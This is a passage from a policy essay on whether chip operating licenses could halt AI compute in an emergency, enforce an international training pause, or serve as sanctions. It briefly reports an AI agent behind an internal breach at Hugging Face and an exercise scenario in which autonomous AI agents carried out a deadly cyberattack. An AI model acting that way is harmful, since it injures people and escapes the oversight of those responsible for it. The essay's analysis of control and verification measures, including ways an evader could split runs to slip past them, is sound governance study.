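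This would still stop only the chips, because a model is stored as files and anyone with a copy can run it on other chips. A ban on restarting would therefore have to cover every large group of chips the model's owner could use, or be combined with control over the copies. OpenAI moved the copies it knew about into restricted storage.

The other possible use is in an emergency whose source nobody knows. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report on four exercises in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not learn until a week later that AI agents acting on their own were responsible. If they suspected China, they wanted to prepare for a conflict, but if they suspected a rogue AI, they wanted China's help. They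 also looked for "no-regret" measures that would make sense whoever was to blame, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised.

A temporary hold on all renewals might also count as a no-regret measure, because a short hold does little harm when licenses are long. If the issuer had stopped signing on July 16 and started again on July 20 for everyone except OpenAI, a company with 100,000 chips on 90-day licenses would have seen about 4,400 of them stop. It would have lost about 2% of its computing over those four days. But 95,600 chips would have kept working, so the hold would have contained almost nothing. Its benefit would be an earlier start to the gradual shutdown if the threat turned out to be real and lasting.

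### When is a stop worth its cost?

An issuer could decide by comparing the harm it expects to prevent with the cost of stopping the chips. It should stop them if

p × r × L > C,

where p is the chance that the threat is real, r is the share of the harm that stopping would avert, L is the size of the harm if nobody acts, and C is the cost of the stop.

In a hypothetical case, the harm would be $1 trillion and stopping would cost $10 billion. If stopping would avert 30% of the harm (r = 0.3), it is worthwhile when the probability p that the threat is real is above 10 ÷ (0.3 × 1,000), or about 3.3%. If it would avert only 1% (r = 0.01), the issuer would need to be certain of the threat just to break even.

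The value of r depends mainly on how long the incident would last compared with how long the licenses last. The next table uses the same invented harm and cost. It assumes that harm is proportional to the number of chips still working, that licenses expire evenly, and that there are no reserves.

| Incident would last | r with 90-day licenses | p needed | r with 7-day licenses | p needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
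| 3 days | 0.017 | 60% | 0.21 | 4.7% |
| 30 days | 0.17 | 6.0% | 0.88 | 1.1% |
| 180 days | 0.75 | 1.3% | 0.98 | 1.0% |

With 90-day licenses, the issuer would therefore need to be fairly sure of a three-day attack before refusing renewals, but a small suspicion of a six-month campaign would be enough to justify refusing them. These values of r are optimistic, because reserve licenses, chips outside the licensing scheme and an operator that moved its work between chips would all lower them. The losses from a refusal would also depend on license length, since weekly licenses would stop more chips sooner.

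The rule is easy to misuse if r compares stopping with doing nothing. The issuer should instead ask how much more harm non-renewal would avert than the next best measure. OpenAI had itself stopped the test by July 20, so refusing to renew its licenses would have added very little, however large L was.

If an issuer acted on every threat with a 3.3% chance of being real, it would stop the chips needlessly about 29 times for each time it was right. On the invented numbers, this would break even, since 30 stops would cost $300 billion and the one justified stop would save $300 billion. But probably no government would tolerate 29 false alarms. And since nobody can measure L for a catastrophe that has never happened, an issuer could justify almost any stop by choosing a large enough figure. The rule is most useful for ruling stops out, because if r is tiny, only a near-certain or enormous threat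 can justify the cost.

### Hospitals, banks and defenders

A blanket stop would harm many people who had nothing to do with the incident. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work that relies on an AI model could be "disrupted overnight" if the model became unavailable. A hospital might lose software that helps to read scans, and a bank might lose the system that flags suspicious payments. The players in the RAND exercises did not know what wider effects their emergency measures would have and asked for more analysis. They also wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and ways to shut down only the riskiest equipment.

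Defenders might need their chips most of all. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events from the attack, and says that this took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download, on its own infrastructure. A long enough blanket stop could have shut down that infrastructure too. On July 20, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was weighing a ban on open-source models, which would have affected the same defence.

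The simplest way to protect essential services would be for the issuer to keep a list of chips whose licenses it would continue to renew. That would work for a hospital with its own chips. But a hospital that uses AI through a cloud company shares chips with other customers, so the cloud company would have to set some aside and register them before any emergency. Hospitals would also need a substitute model, in case their usual one had become dangerous.

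The dangerous model could keep running on exempt chips, because an ordinary operating license allows a chip to run anything. If 5% of a 100,000-chip fleet were exempt, 5,000 chips would still work after the other licenses expired, which could be enough for a cyberattack. The issuer would need some way to check what those chips were running. Barnett and colleagues mention possibly allowing only "verified workloads", which inspectors might have to check.

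A list drawn up in advance would also miss some people who needed an exemption. Nobody listing hospitals and banks would have thought to include Hugging Face. The issuer could accept emergency requests and send a license within minutes of approving one, but deciding which to approve would be difficult. The commercial models' filters failed Hugging Face because, as the company put it, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". Officials sorting through hundreds of urgent requests could easily make the same mistake.

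## Could it enforce an international pause on AI training?

Withholding operating licenses would stop AI training, but it would also stop the same chips from running finished models, which most plans for a training pause would allow. To halt only training, an issuer would need evidence of what each chip was doing. Human inspectors could supply much of it if states let them in, but most of the technical methods that might replace them need years of development.

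In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole AI industry to slow down, and executives at OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft voiced similar concerns, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). The science magazine Nautilus reports that the American and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, so there is not yet an international agreement for licenses to enforce.

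### A "pause button" for chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and seven co-authors, argues for enforcing a pause with licenses. They argue that a pause should limit the total FLOP used to train a model, which regulators can count before the model exists, because tests of a finished model can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. Each chip's license would carry a budget of FLOP, and the operator would have to ask a national regulator or treaty body for more. The authority could approve requests automatically in normal times and refuse them when the risk was high. They call this power to refuse a "controllable pause button".

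Al Ramiah and her co-authors don't expect licenses to enforce a pause on their own. Their plan also includes chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers, and controls on production and exports. They rate firmware licensing as easy to introduce, perhaps within a year, but weak against tampering.

A FLOP budget sounds well matched to a limit on training, but answering a customer's question uses FLOP too. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second, and achieves 40% of that speed in practice. The fleet delivers

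100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP per second.

To keep the company below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, one of the ceilings that regulators have discussed, the issuer would have to limit each chip to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. A chip in steady use would reach that limit in under three days, whether it was training a model or running a chatbot. If the issuer then granted more FLOP to keep the chatbot running, the company could use them to train past the ceiling. Petrie's licenses, which count clock cycles, have the same flaw.

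The difference matters because a pause on training alone might cost the industry fairly little. Analysts told the Los Angeles Times that current models could continue to serve customers, and one expected no "material slowdown" in the industry's growth. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a simple rule for a temporary pause, which would require companies to use all their computing power for inference. Mass non-renewal would cost far more. Anthropic alone took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026, which it could not earn with its chips off.

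*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers a similar shutdown as a last resort. If states did not trust any method of monitoring chips, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors from rival states confirm that they were off. Barnett notes that this would make restraint much more costly, because it would give up the economic benefits of inference. Mass non-renewal would have the same cost.

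### A run that has already started

Refusing licenses might also fail to stop a training run in progress. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train Grok 4. The example fleet would need

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 12.5 million seconds ≈ 145 days.

More recent runs are similar in length. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that OpenAI probably trained GPT-6 Astra for four to six months on more than 100,000 chips.

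With staggered 90-day licenses and no reserves, the fleet can still do the equivalent of 45 days of work at full capacity after the issuer stops renewing. That is about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, or 31% of the run. A developer that had already trained for 100 days could finish if it could keep training on a shrinking number of chips. If every chip also had one reserve license, the fleet would have the equivalent of 135 days left, and a run only ten days old could finish.

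Unlike an emergency pause, an agreed pause has a starting date that everyone knows in advance, so the issuer could choose license lengths that made nearly all licenses expire around that day. But the chips that serve customers would also need new licenses then, and the issuer would have to decide which to sign.

### How low a treaty might set the limit

Some proposals would ban training runs far smaller than Grok 4's. The most detailed is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) a threat to human survival. The treaty, set out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), would have a coalition led by the United States and China ban all training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Runs between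 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Existing models would stay in use.

The ban would cover models well behind the current frontier. DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, four times the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model. *AI breakout time* gives another reason for a low limit. Existing models already help researchers build the next ones, so the closer models are to dangerous capabilities when a pause begins, the less time a violator needs to reach them.

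The draft also forbids keeping more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. The table shows why the limit is so low by comparing the full fleet with groups of 128 and 16 chips, using the example's assumptions about speed.

| Size of run | 100,000 chips | 128 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP (approval needed above this) | 4 minutes | 2.3 days | 18 days |
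| 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP (banned above this) | 7 hours | 226 days | 5 years |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP (Grok 4) | 145 days | 310 years | 2,500 years |

The large fleet would cross the MIRI limit in seven hours, so even a one-day license would last too long to prevent that. The issuer would have to know about a coming training run before signing the license.

Scher and colleagues would therefore start with inspectors who have continuing physical access to the chips. The inspectors would first determine whether the chips were training new models or running existing ones. Meanwhile, the coalition would develop tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips to make the same check, which would permit more uses with fewer inspections. It would use export controls, sanctions and visa bans against states that refused to comply, and would disrupt their projects if necessary. Operating licenses could support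 such a treaty but couldn't replace the monitoring.

### Ways to spare inference

The issuer could renew licenses only for operators who prove what their chips have been running. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a method called "compute accounting". The operator keeps a register of every job, and inspectors check it, partly by re-running some of the jobs. The operator then shows that the unexplained hours of chip time are too few for a forbidden training run. Inspectors would have to re-run the jobs in a data center that both sides trusted not to leak the operator's secrets, a requirement Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

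The proof would also have to be nearly complete. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, a post on the Alignment Forum, lists three standards and asks for at least one of them:

- The operator accounts for more than 95% of the chips' computation.
- The operator wipes the chips' memory every few minutes, which would make it hard for a training run to build on its earlier work.
- Inspectors recompute the chips' outputs closely enough to leave almost no room for hidden data.

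The post's author knew of no prototype that met any of these. The first would still leave some computation unexplained, and in the example that 5% comes to 2 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP per second. At that rate, a training run the size of Grok 4's would take almost eight years, but a run could reach the MIRI limit in under six days.

States could arrange inspections inside the companies sooner. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "Whole-Lab Inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors could walk around AI companies and read, but not alter, their messages, code and records of chip use. This needs no new hardware, because the companies already run the monitoring systems. Licenses would add some enforcement, since an operator with inconsistent records would get no new licenses. But inspectors would miss a project in a building they didn't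 know about. Long licenses would also weaken the penalty, because the example fleet can do 3.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, well over half the compute used to train Grok 4, on a single set of 90-day licenses.

A stricter method is to approve each job before it runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which the chips for a training run would start working only after every party had cryptographically approved the workload. This would require something attached to the chip that could recognise the job, such as a flexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee), a second processor sealed in a tamper-proof case with the AI chip, where it could monitor every instruction and data transfer. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* puts this several years away, but Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one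 version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

A developer might still split a forbidden training run into many small jobs that each looked harmless. FlexHEGs could counter this by having each processor record how much computation had gone into its part of the work and pass that figure on with the result. Inspectors could then add up all the computation used on a finished model since the start of its training.

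Controlling the connections between chips may be simpler, because training on many chips at once requires them to exchange a great deal of data. The issuer could offer one license for chips in small, isolated groups and another for chips in large clusters, and stop renewing only the second during a pause. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast internal links and outside links that are fast enough to send answers to customers but too slow for joint training with other groups. They think this would take only minor changes to existing technology. Inspectors would need to visit the chips but would not need to see anyone's code.

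A single group could still reach the MIRI limit in 226 days, as the table shows, though it could never train a new frontier model by itself. Better methods of training over slow connections are a bigger worry. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* cites research from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, that achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the bandwidth. Al Ramiah and her co-authors conclude that limits on connections may soon lose much of their value.

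Finally, manufacturers could make chips that only do inference. Taalas, a Toronto start-up, has built a finished model into the circuits of its HC1 chip. AI Central's *Hardwired* reports that the chip runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and that Taalas claims 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, though nobody had published independent tests. AMD bought Taalas in August 2026, according to a SiliconANGLE report cited in *Hardwired Distributed Processing Units for Inference* (2026). The model's behaviour can still be adjusted with adapters, small add-ons that a developer could train on other chips.

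All four methods would let AI systems help with AI research, because that work is inference. Barnett warns that a model able to automate such research could drive rapid progress through inference alone. Researchers could then find ways to train better models with less computing power, even if all chips were used within the rules.

### Stopping production instead

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Three of them, Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday, explain in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that governments would stop factories from making chips capable of training new frontier models. The factories would make inference-only chips instead, and governments would phase out the old chips as the new ones arrived. The pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more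 efficient.

The plan takes advantage of how few companies can make advanced chips. ASML's most advanced lithography machines, for example, depend on mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Koopmanschap and Barten also consider production controls feasible. They would track every new chip from the factory to a monitored data center and halt production at any factory where chips couldn't be tracked. Barnett and colleagues suggest using satellite images and electricity monitoring to confirm that a factory has closed.

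For the first few years, though, the main danger would come from chips already in use. Fithian told Nautilus that governments would have to register the vast majority of these chips and use tools still in development to check that they weren't training AI. He expects purchase and tax records to help, since a business that hides millions of dollars of equipment from the tax authorities loses a large deduction.

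Finding the vast majority of the chips may not be enough. If the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips are as fast as those in the example, the 100,000 needed for a 145-day run are only about 0.5% of them. But an evader would have a hard time gathering that many, since the unregistered chips would probably belong to many owners, and would then have to hide a huge operation that used a lot of power for months. Eichengreen and colleagues accept that a small training run on a single computer may be impossible to detect, but they think a run well beyond the current frontier would need hundreds of thousands of chips.

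Operating licenses might be more useful for an international pause than for a sudden shutdown. As inference-only chips came into service, the issuer could let licenses for a similar amount of older computing power expire. Training capacity would disappear gradually while customers kept their service. Some old chips would need to stay licensed, because the proposal in Mint allows for internationally governed "scientific preserves" where researchers could use training-capable chips for declared projects. According to the same piece, the companies whose models existed before the pause could become privileged monopolists unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

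### Holding everyone to the pause, or punishing one violator

The issuer could refuse to renew every participant's licenses to enforce a pause, or refuse to renew one participant's licenses to punish it for breaking the pause. Al Ramiah and her co-authors mix the two uses in their examples, in which the issuer might deny renewals because of the general level of risk, or because a particular chip had moved to a prohibited country or had links to a banned organisation.

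When licenses are used to hold everyone to a pause, issuing them is routine. Every operator submits the same kind of evidence of compliance and receives a license for inference, and an operator that submits no evidence gets no license. The issuer doesn't have to accuse anybody, and most chips keep working. The system's effectiveness depends almost entirely on the quality of the evidence.

As a penalty, refusal starts only after someone discovers a violation and the issuer accepts the evidence. Stopping inference is then no longer a flaw, because losing AI services is part of the deterrent. But the penalty may come too late to prevent the harm. If inspectors discovered the 145-day run on day 100, the remaining licenses would be enough to complete it. Refusal also wouldn't remove the finished model. Barnett points out that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips for training but only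 a few to run, and a violator could keep a few unlicensed chips.

The penalty would weaken as a pause went on. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) observes that computing power keeps growing during a pause even if everyone complies, so the later a state starts cheating, the less time it needs to pass the frozen frontier. If the example fleet doubled every year, the 145-day run would take 36 days after two years and less than five days after five. Refusing to renew 90-day licenses might deter such a run but could hardly interrupt it. To keep up, the issuer would have to shorten the licenses, or the agreement would have to cap the number of chips, as the hardwired pause does.

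### How the option could expire

A government that waits may lose the ability to impose a pause. Barnett lists 15 ways this could happen, such as chips spreading to places no government can track or the public becoming dependent on AI. He judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

Continued progress in training methods is another of the five. Estimates of how fast it cuts the computing power needed for a given level of ability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. At the slow end, it would take a little less than six years before a developer could stay under the MIRI limit and still match a model that takes 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train today. At the fast end, it would take about 18 months. Licenses could not prevent this, because the training would be within the permitted limit. The MIRI draft therefore restricts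 some AI research as well as the size of training runs, and Barnett thinks a pause of more than a few months would probably need such restrictions.

If someone did train a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would need to control inference too. They couldn't rely on a promise to delete it, since even the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. A license that stops both training and inference would then be the right kind. But the issuer would have to cover even small groups of chips, and by then it might not know where they were.

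Because nobody knows when the point of no return will come, Barnett recommends that governments preserve the option to pause now, while doing so is relatively cheap. For licensing, that would mean building the mechanism into chips before anyone has agreed to a pause.

### How a pause would end

If a pause agreement relied only on inspectors, a company could resume training the day the agreement lapsed. With licenses, the chips reserved for training would stay off until the issuer signed new licenses. Anyone able to block those signatures could therefore prolong the pause by doing nothing, unless the agreement set a deadline for signing.

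*Agreements Have a Clock* describes the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China would agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. The MIRI draft would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which might take decades.

*The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* notes that some past moratoria ended quickly, such as the voluntary halt to recombinant DNA research in 1974, while governments later wrote others into law as indefinite bans. It argues that an indefinite AI pause would be much worse than a brief one and would probably do more harm than good. Even someone who favoured a long pause might worry that states would refuse to join one with no visible end.

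If a pause has a fixed end date, states and companies know what they are giving up, but the date may arrive before anyone has solved the problem that led to the pause. Everyone also has a reason to prepare to resume training on the same day. If computing power doubled every year, there would be 32 times as much at the end of a five-year pause as at the start, and the first new models could be far more capable than the old ones.

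The alternative is to require a test before training restarts. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, would have companies stop certain work when a model failed tests for dangerous capabilities, and resume only after meeting set conditions. The pause would then last as long as its purpose required. But Scher and Thiergart describe the science of testing models as still in its early stages, and a state that benefited from the pause could keep finding reasons to fail its rivals' models.

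An agreement could combine the two by setting a date on which the issuer must resume signing unless the members agree to extend the pause based on stated evidence. When licenses enforce the pause, this seems safer than a test alone, because a dispute over the test would otherwise keep the training chips off indefinitely. It would appeal less to someone who thinks training is so dangerous that it should stay banned until a test is passed, however long the dispute lasts.

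Training could also resume in stages. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes how Anthropic restored access to its most capable class of model in steps, finishing on July 1, 2026. It did so after training a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block a known way around the model's safeguards. Existing rules for stopping AI almost entirely omit staged reopening. Licenses would suit it well because the issuer could first sign them for a few monitored clusters, check the models those clusters produced, and only then raise the limit for everyone else.

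## Would cutting off a state's chips change what it does?

Refusing to renew a state's operating licenses would probably not make it abandon a policy it thought vital. Past sanctions have worked more often when the demand was modest and the target was friendly, and some threats succeed before anyone carries them out. The issuer might also want to stop the chips whether or not the state changed its policy.

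### What the issuer wants

A government may impose a sanction to change the target's policy, to deny it a capability or to warn other states. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, uses "economic sanctions" only for pressure meant to change political behaviour. He uses "economic warfare" for attempts to damage a rival's economy in order to weaken its military, and judges them by the fall in military production rather than the loss of national income.

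If the aim is to change a state's policy, the state has to make a decision, and refusing to renew its chip licenses gives it a reason to decide early. More of its chips stop working each day, but the issuer can restart them all as soon as the state agrees to change the policy.

An issuer that wants to deny a state a capability doesn't need the state's agreement. It succeeds to the extent that the state's computing power falls. But the state would choose which users lost access. As the example fleet ran down, the government could reserve the last 10,000 working chips for its army, so companies and universities might lose their AI services well before the armed forces did. Pape notes that even unpopular rulers can often shift the burden of sanctions onto their opponents.

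A refusal might also deter other states from similar conduct. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) cites research by Petrescu on sanctions against countries involved in military conflicts. Petrescu found that the sanctions modestly reduced the number of new conflicts that the targets and similar countries entered over the next five years. But a refusal to renew chip licenses might instead lead other governments to stop buying chips that need a license.

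These aims can conflict. To change a policy, the issuer must promise to renew the licenses if the target complies, but to deny a capability it must keep refusing. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes this confusion in American export controls, some of which are meant to hold back China's chip industry and others to extract concessions. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. In July it promised to allow them again, and officials said for the first time that the ban had been a bargaining chip from the start. Nobody had made a demand of China before then, so it is hard to see how China could have responded to one.

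### How it would differ from an export ban

An export ban leaves installed chips running, so its effect depends on how fast the state is adding new ones. Suppose a state has 100,000 covered chips and expects 50,000 more to arrive evenly over the coming year. It would have 125,000 chip-years of computing that year. A complete export ban would cut this to 100,000, a loss of 20%. Mass non-renewal, with 90-day licenses and no reserves, would leave about 12,300 chip-years, a loss of 90%.

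The export ban becomes more effective with time. If the state had planned to add another 50,000 chips in the second year, the ban would reduce its computing that year by 43%. A government that wants to slow a rival over several years may therefore achieve much of its aim through export controls, without power over chips already in use. Non-renewal would matter most when a government wants results within months.

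### How often sanctions work

Hufbauer and colleagues studied 174 sanctions cases that began between 1914 and 2000. They split some cases by target, goal or period, which gave them 204 results. They scored each result from 1 to 4 on how far the sender got the policy it wanted, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. A result needed at least 3 on both scales, so a complete policy victory in which sanctions played only a small part (4 × 2 = 8) didn't count.

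By this measure 34% succeeded, but the rate depended on the goal:

| Sender's goal | Results judged | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change, such as freeing a prisoner | 43 | 51% |
| Changing or democratising a government | 80 | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 19 | 21% |
| Weakening a state's military | 29 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 33 | 30% |

A demand to release a detained engineer might belong in the top row, while a demand to close a national AI programme would belong in a lower one.

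Pape re-examined an earlier edition of the same study, which claimed 40 successes in 115 cases, and accepted only five successes, or about 4% of all cases. Of the other 35, he found that force had settled the dispute in 18 and that there was no evidence the target had made the demanded concession in eight. He judged that six weren't economic sanctions and called three indeterminate. Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of the original researchers, disputed his recount, and he defended it in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work*.

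The disagreement is largely about when sanctions should get credit. Pape asked whether sanctions work on their own, while Hufbauer and colleagues also counted cases in which sanctions contributed significantly alongside other pressure. Their results are closer to Pape's for hostile targets. They report success in only 19% of those cases, and seven of the nine successes involved military force or the threat of it. That implies about 47 cases against hostile targets, and sanctions succeeded without force or the threat of it in two of them, or about 4%.

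The size of the economic damage also matters. Successful sanctions cost the target 3.3% of its national income on average, against 1.6% for failed ones. Cutting off chips might not yet do that much harm. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour per chip, 100,000 chips would earn about $1.75 billion a year, less than 0.2% of a $1 trillion economy. The loss would be larger if hospitals, banks and factories relied on those chips, and it would grow as they relied on them more.

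Comprehensive sanctions also succeed more often than narrow ones. CNAS's *Five Key Conditions Associated with Successful Sanctions Outcomes* (2019) puts the success rate of conventional trade and financial sanctions at about 40%, and that of most targeted measures, including those aimed at a single sector, at about 20%. Non-renewal on its own would target a single sector, but a government could combine it with other measures, such as cutting off banks.

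### Threats that leave no sanction to count

A study that counts only imposed sanctions leaves out the threats that worked. Suppose a government threatens 100 states, and 60 give in at once. It imposes sanctions on the other 40, and 10 of those later concede. Such a study would find a success rate of 25%, although the government got its way in 70 disputes. The 40 that faced sanctions were also the most determined to resist, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how the other 60 would have responded to sanctions.

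Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, tried to correct for this by collecting threats as well as sanctions. Of their 1,412 cases, 845 led to sanctions and 567 ended as threats. The success rate depends on the definition:

- If success means that the target gave in at least partly, the rate is 27%, or 37.5% after excluding cases that were still going on or had no known outcome.
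- If negotiated settlements also count, it is 41%, or 56% with the same exclusions.

On the broader definition, 262 of the 576 successes came before the sender had imposed anything. If cases without a known outcome count as failures, 46% of the cases that ended as threats succeeded, compared with 37% of those that led to sanctions. But nearly half of all the cases were purely trade disputes, in which the target often had less at stake than in a dispute over weapons or territory. Governments may also avoid threats they expect to fail. The figures therefore don't show that an issuer could threaten any state and succeed 46% of the time.

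The effect of operating licenses would also be hard to judge, because every state with covered chips would always know that the issuer could refuse the next renewal. If a state behaved well, nobody could tell whether fear of losing its chips had anything to do with it, and the scheme's supporters could claim every year of good behavior as a success. Morgan and colleagues leave most standing threats of this kind out of their data. For example, an American law may promise sanctions against any country that tests a nuclear weapon, but they don't count it as a threat against the many countries that have no intention of testing one.

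### Uranium for Tarapur

The closest older case involves reactor fuel, which runs out and needs replacing, like an operating license. In 1963 the United States agreed to supply low-enriched uranium for 30 years to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Bombay. India agreed to use no other enriched uranium there until 1993, according to a minister's statement in *Reported Decision of United States Government to Terminate Nuclear Fuel Supply Agreement* (1981), a record from the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament.

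India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and American deliveries began to slow. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then required foreign buyers, after a grace period, to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. India already accepted inspections at Tarapur but refused to extend them to its other facilities. Its government argued that a new American law could not change an existing agreement between the two countries.

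In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to approve export licenses for two shipments of fuel to India, totalling about 40 tonnes, but President Jimmy Carter overruled it in June. In *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India*, Carter (1980) argued that withholding the fuel would work against the law's purpose, because India could claim that the United States had broken the agreement and that India was therefore free to reprocess the used fuel, which would yield plutonium. He also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

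Congress could have blocked the shipments if both chambers had voted against them. The House of Representatives voted against them by 298 to 98, but the Senate allowed them by 48 to 46, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the votes. In April 1981 American negotiators said that US law prevented them from promising more fuel, and suggested that the two countries might end the agreement amicably. Only one of the two shipments had reached India by October 1982.

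India did not open its other facilities or cancel the agreement. The foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, told parliament that Tarapur would keep running whatever happened. In July 1982 the United States itself proposed that France supply the fuel under the 1963 agreement. France then asked for safeguards that would continue after 1993, and India refused. Rajya Sabha's *Oral Answers to Questions* (1982) records Rao telling the upper house that India would not change its position even if the French deal failed. In November, France agreed to supply the fuel, hours before President François Mitterrand arrived in India, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *France, India negotiate arms and trade deals* (1982).

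The United States could perhaps still have used the fuel as leverage. Wisconsin Project's *Tarapur* (1984) argued that because France was acting on America's behalf, the United States could tell it to suspend deliveries until India accepted lasting controls on the plutonium. But French deliveries continued until the agreement ended in 1993. By then France had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it demanded the same inspections the United States had. India refused again, and France stopped supplying fuel.

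India had meanwhile developed a fuel that partly replaced enriched uranium, the Indian magazine Frontline reports. China reportedly supplied 30 tonnes of enriched uranium in 1994–95, and Russia supplied another 50 tonnes under a 2000 agreement. Russia stopped in 2004 under pressure from other nuclear suppliers, according to Nuclear Engineering International. India tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and has never signed the treaty. In 2008 the supplier countries exempted India from the requirement to allow inspections of all its nuclear facilities, after it agreed to open its civilian facilities but not its military ones.

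The cut-off had at best partly succeeded in changing India's policy after 30 years, and many other things had changed by then. It didn't close the plant either. In 1982, a member of parliament quoted the prime minister as saying the existing fuel would last until 1984, so India had time to find another supplier.

A state that lost its operating licenses would have less time to respond. No other country could replace the issuer the way France replaced America as a supplier of enriched uranium, because the chips would accept only licenses signed with the issuer's private key. The state would have to find other chips, rent computing power or break the licensing mechanism. Carter's worry would still apply. An owner who receives licenses has a reason to send the issuer meter readings and leave the chips intact, but has little to lose by tampering with them once the issuer refuses to renew.

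### Microsoft and an Indian refinery

On July 22, 2025, Microsoft suspended email and other services that Nayara Energy was already using. Nayara runs a large oil refinery in western India, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49% of it. The European Union had imposed sanctions on Nayara four days earlier, but neither India nor the United States had sanctions on it at the time.

Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, and sued Microsoft in the Delhi High Court. It argued that it had paid for its software licenses and that Microsoft had shut it out of its own data. Microsoft restored the services by July 30, about eight days after suspending them, and the case ended without a ruling on who was right.

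Microsoft won no concession by cutting off Nayara, and it had not asked for one. It seems to have been trying to comply with European law, and Nayara could not have satisfied the European Union unless its ownership or its Russian business changed. The episode shows how quickly a supplier can interrupt a service that a company uses every day. The supplier can also be vulnerable, since Microsoft has a large business in India and had to answer to an Indian court.

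### Ukraine loses American intelligence

The United States got a quicker result from Ukraine in March 2025. Presidents Donald Trump and Volodymyr Zelensky quarrelled in front of reporters at the White House on February 28. Trump halted military aid on March 3, and two days later American officials confirmed that he had also paused sharing intelligence, which Ukraine used to find targets and get warning of missile attacks. Maxar, an American satellite company, also cut off Ukraine's access to images supplied through a US government programme.

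Zelensky had already called the quarrel regrettable and said he was ready to negotiate and sign an agreement on Ukraine's minerals. On March 11, at talks in Saudi Arabia, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire if Russia accepted it too. The United States immediately resumed intelligence sharing and military aid. The intelligence pause had lasted about a week.

Ukraine had strong reasons to give way. France said it would continue to share its own intelligence, but European governments couldn't quickly replace what the United States supplied. The demand was also fairly easy to meet, since the ceasefire would bind Ukraine only if Russia agreed, and Russia did not. The simultaneous halt in weapons deliveries also put pressure on Ukraine, so the intelligence pause was only part of the reason it gave way. It is also unclear how much harm the pause did on the battlefield, because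 Russian troops were already advancing in the Kursk region when it began.

### What makes a threat credible

A target has to compare what happens if it refuses with what happens if it complies. It has a reason to comply if

(q − s) × D > K,

where D is the damage a cut-off would do, q is the chance of a cut-off if it refuses, s is the chance of a cut-off even if it complies, and K is the cost of complying.

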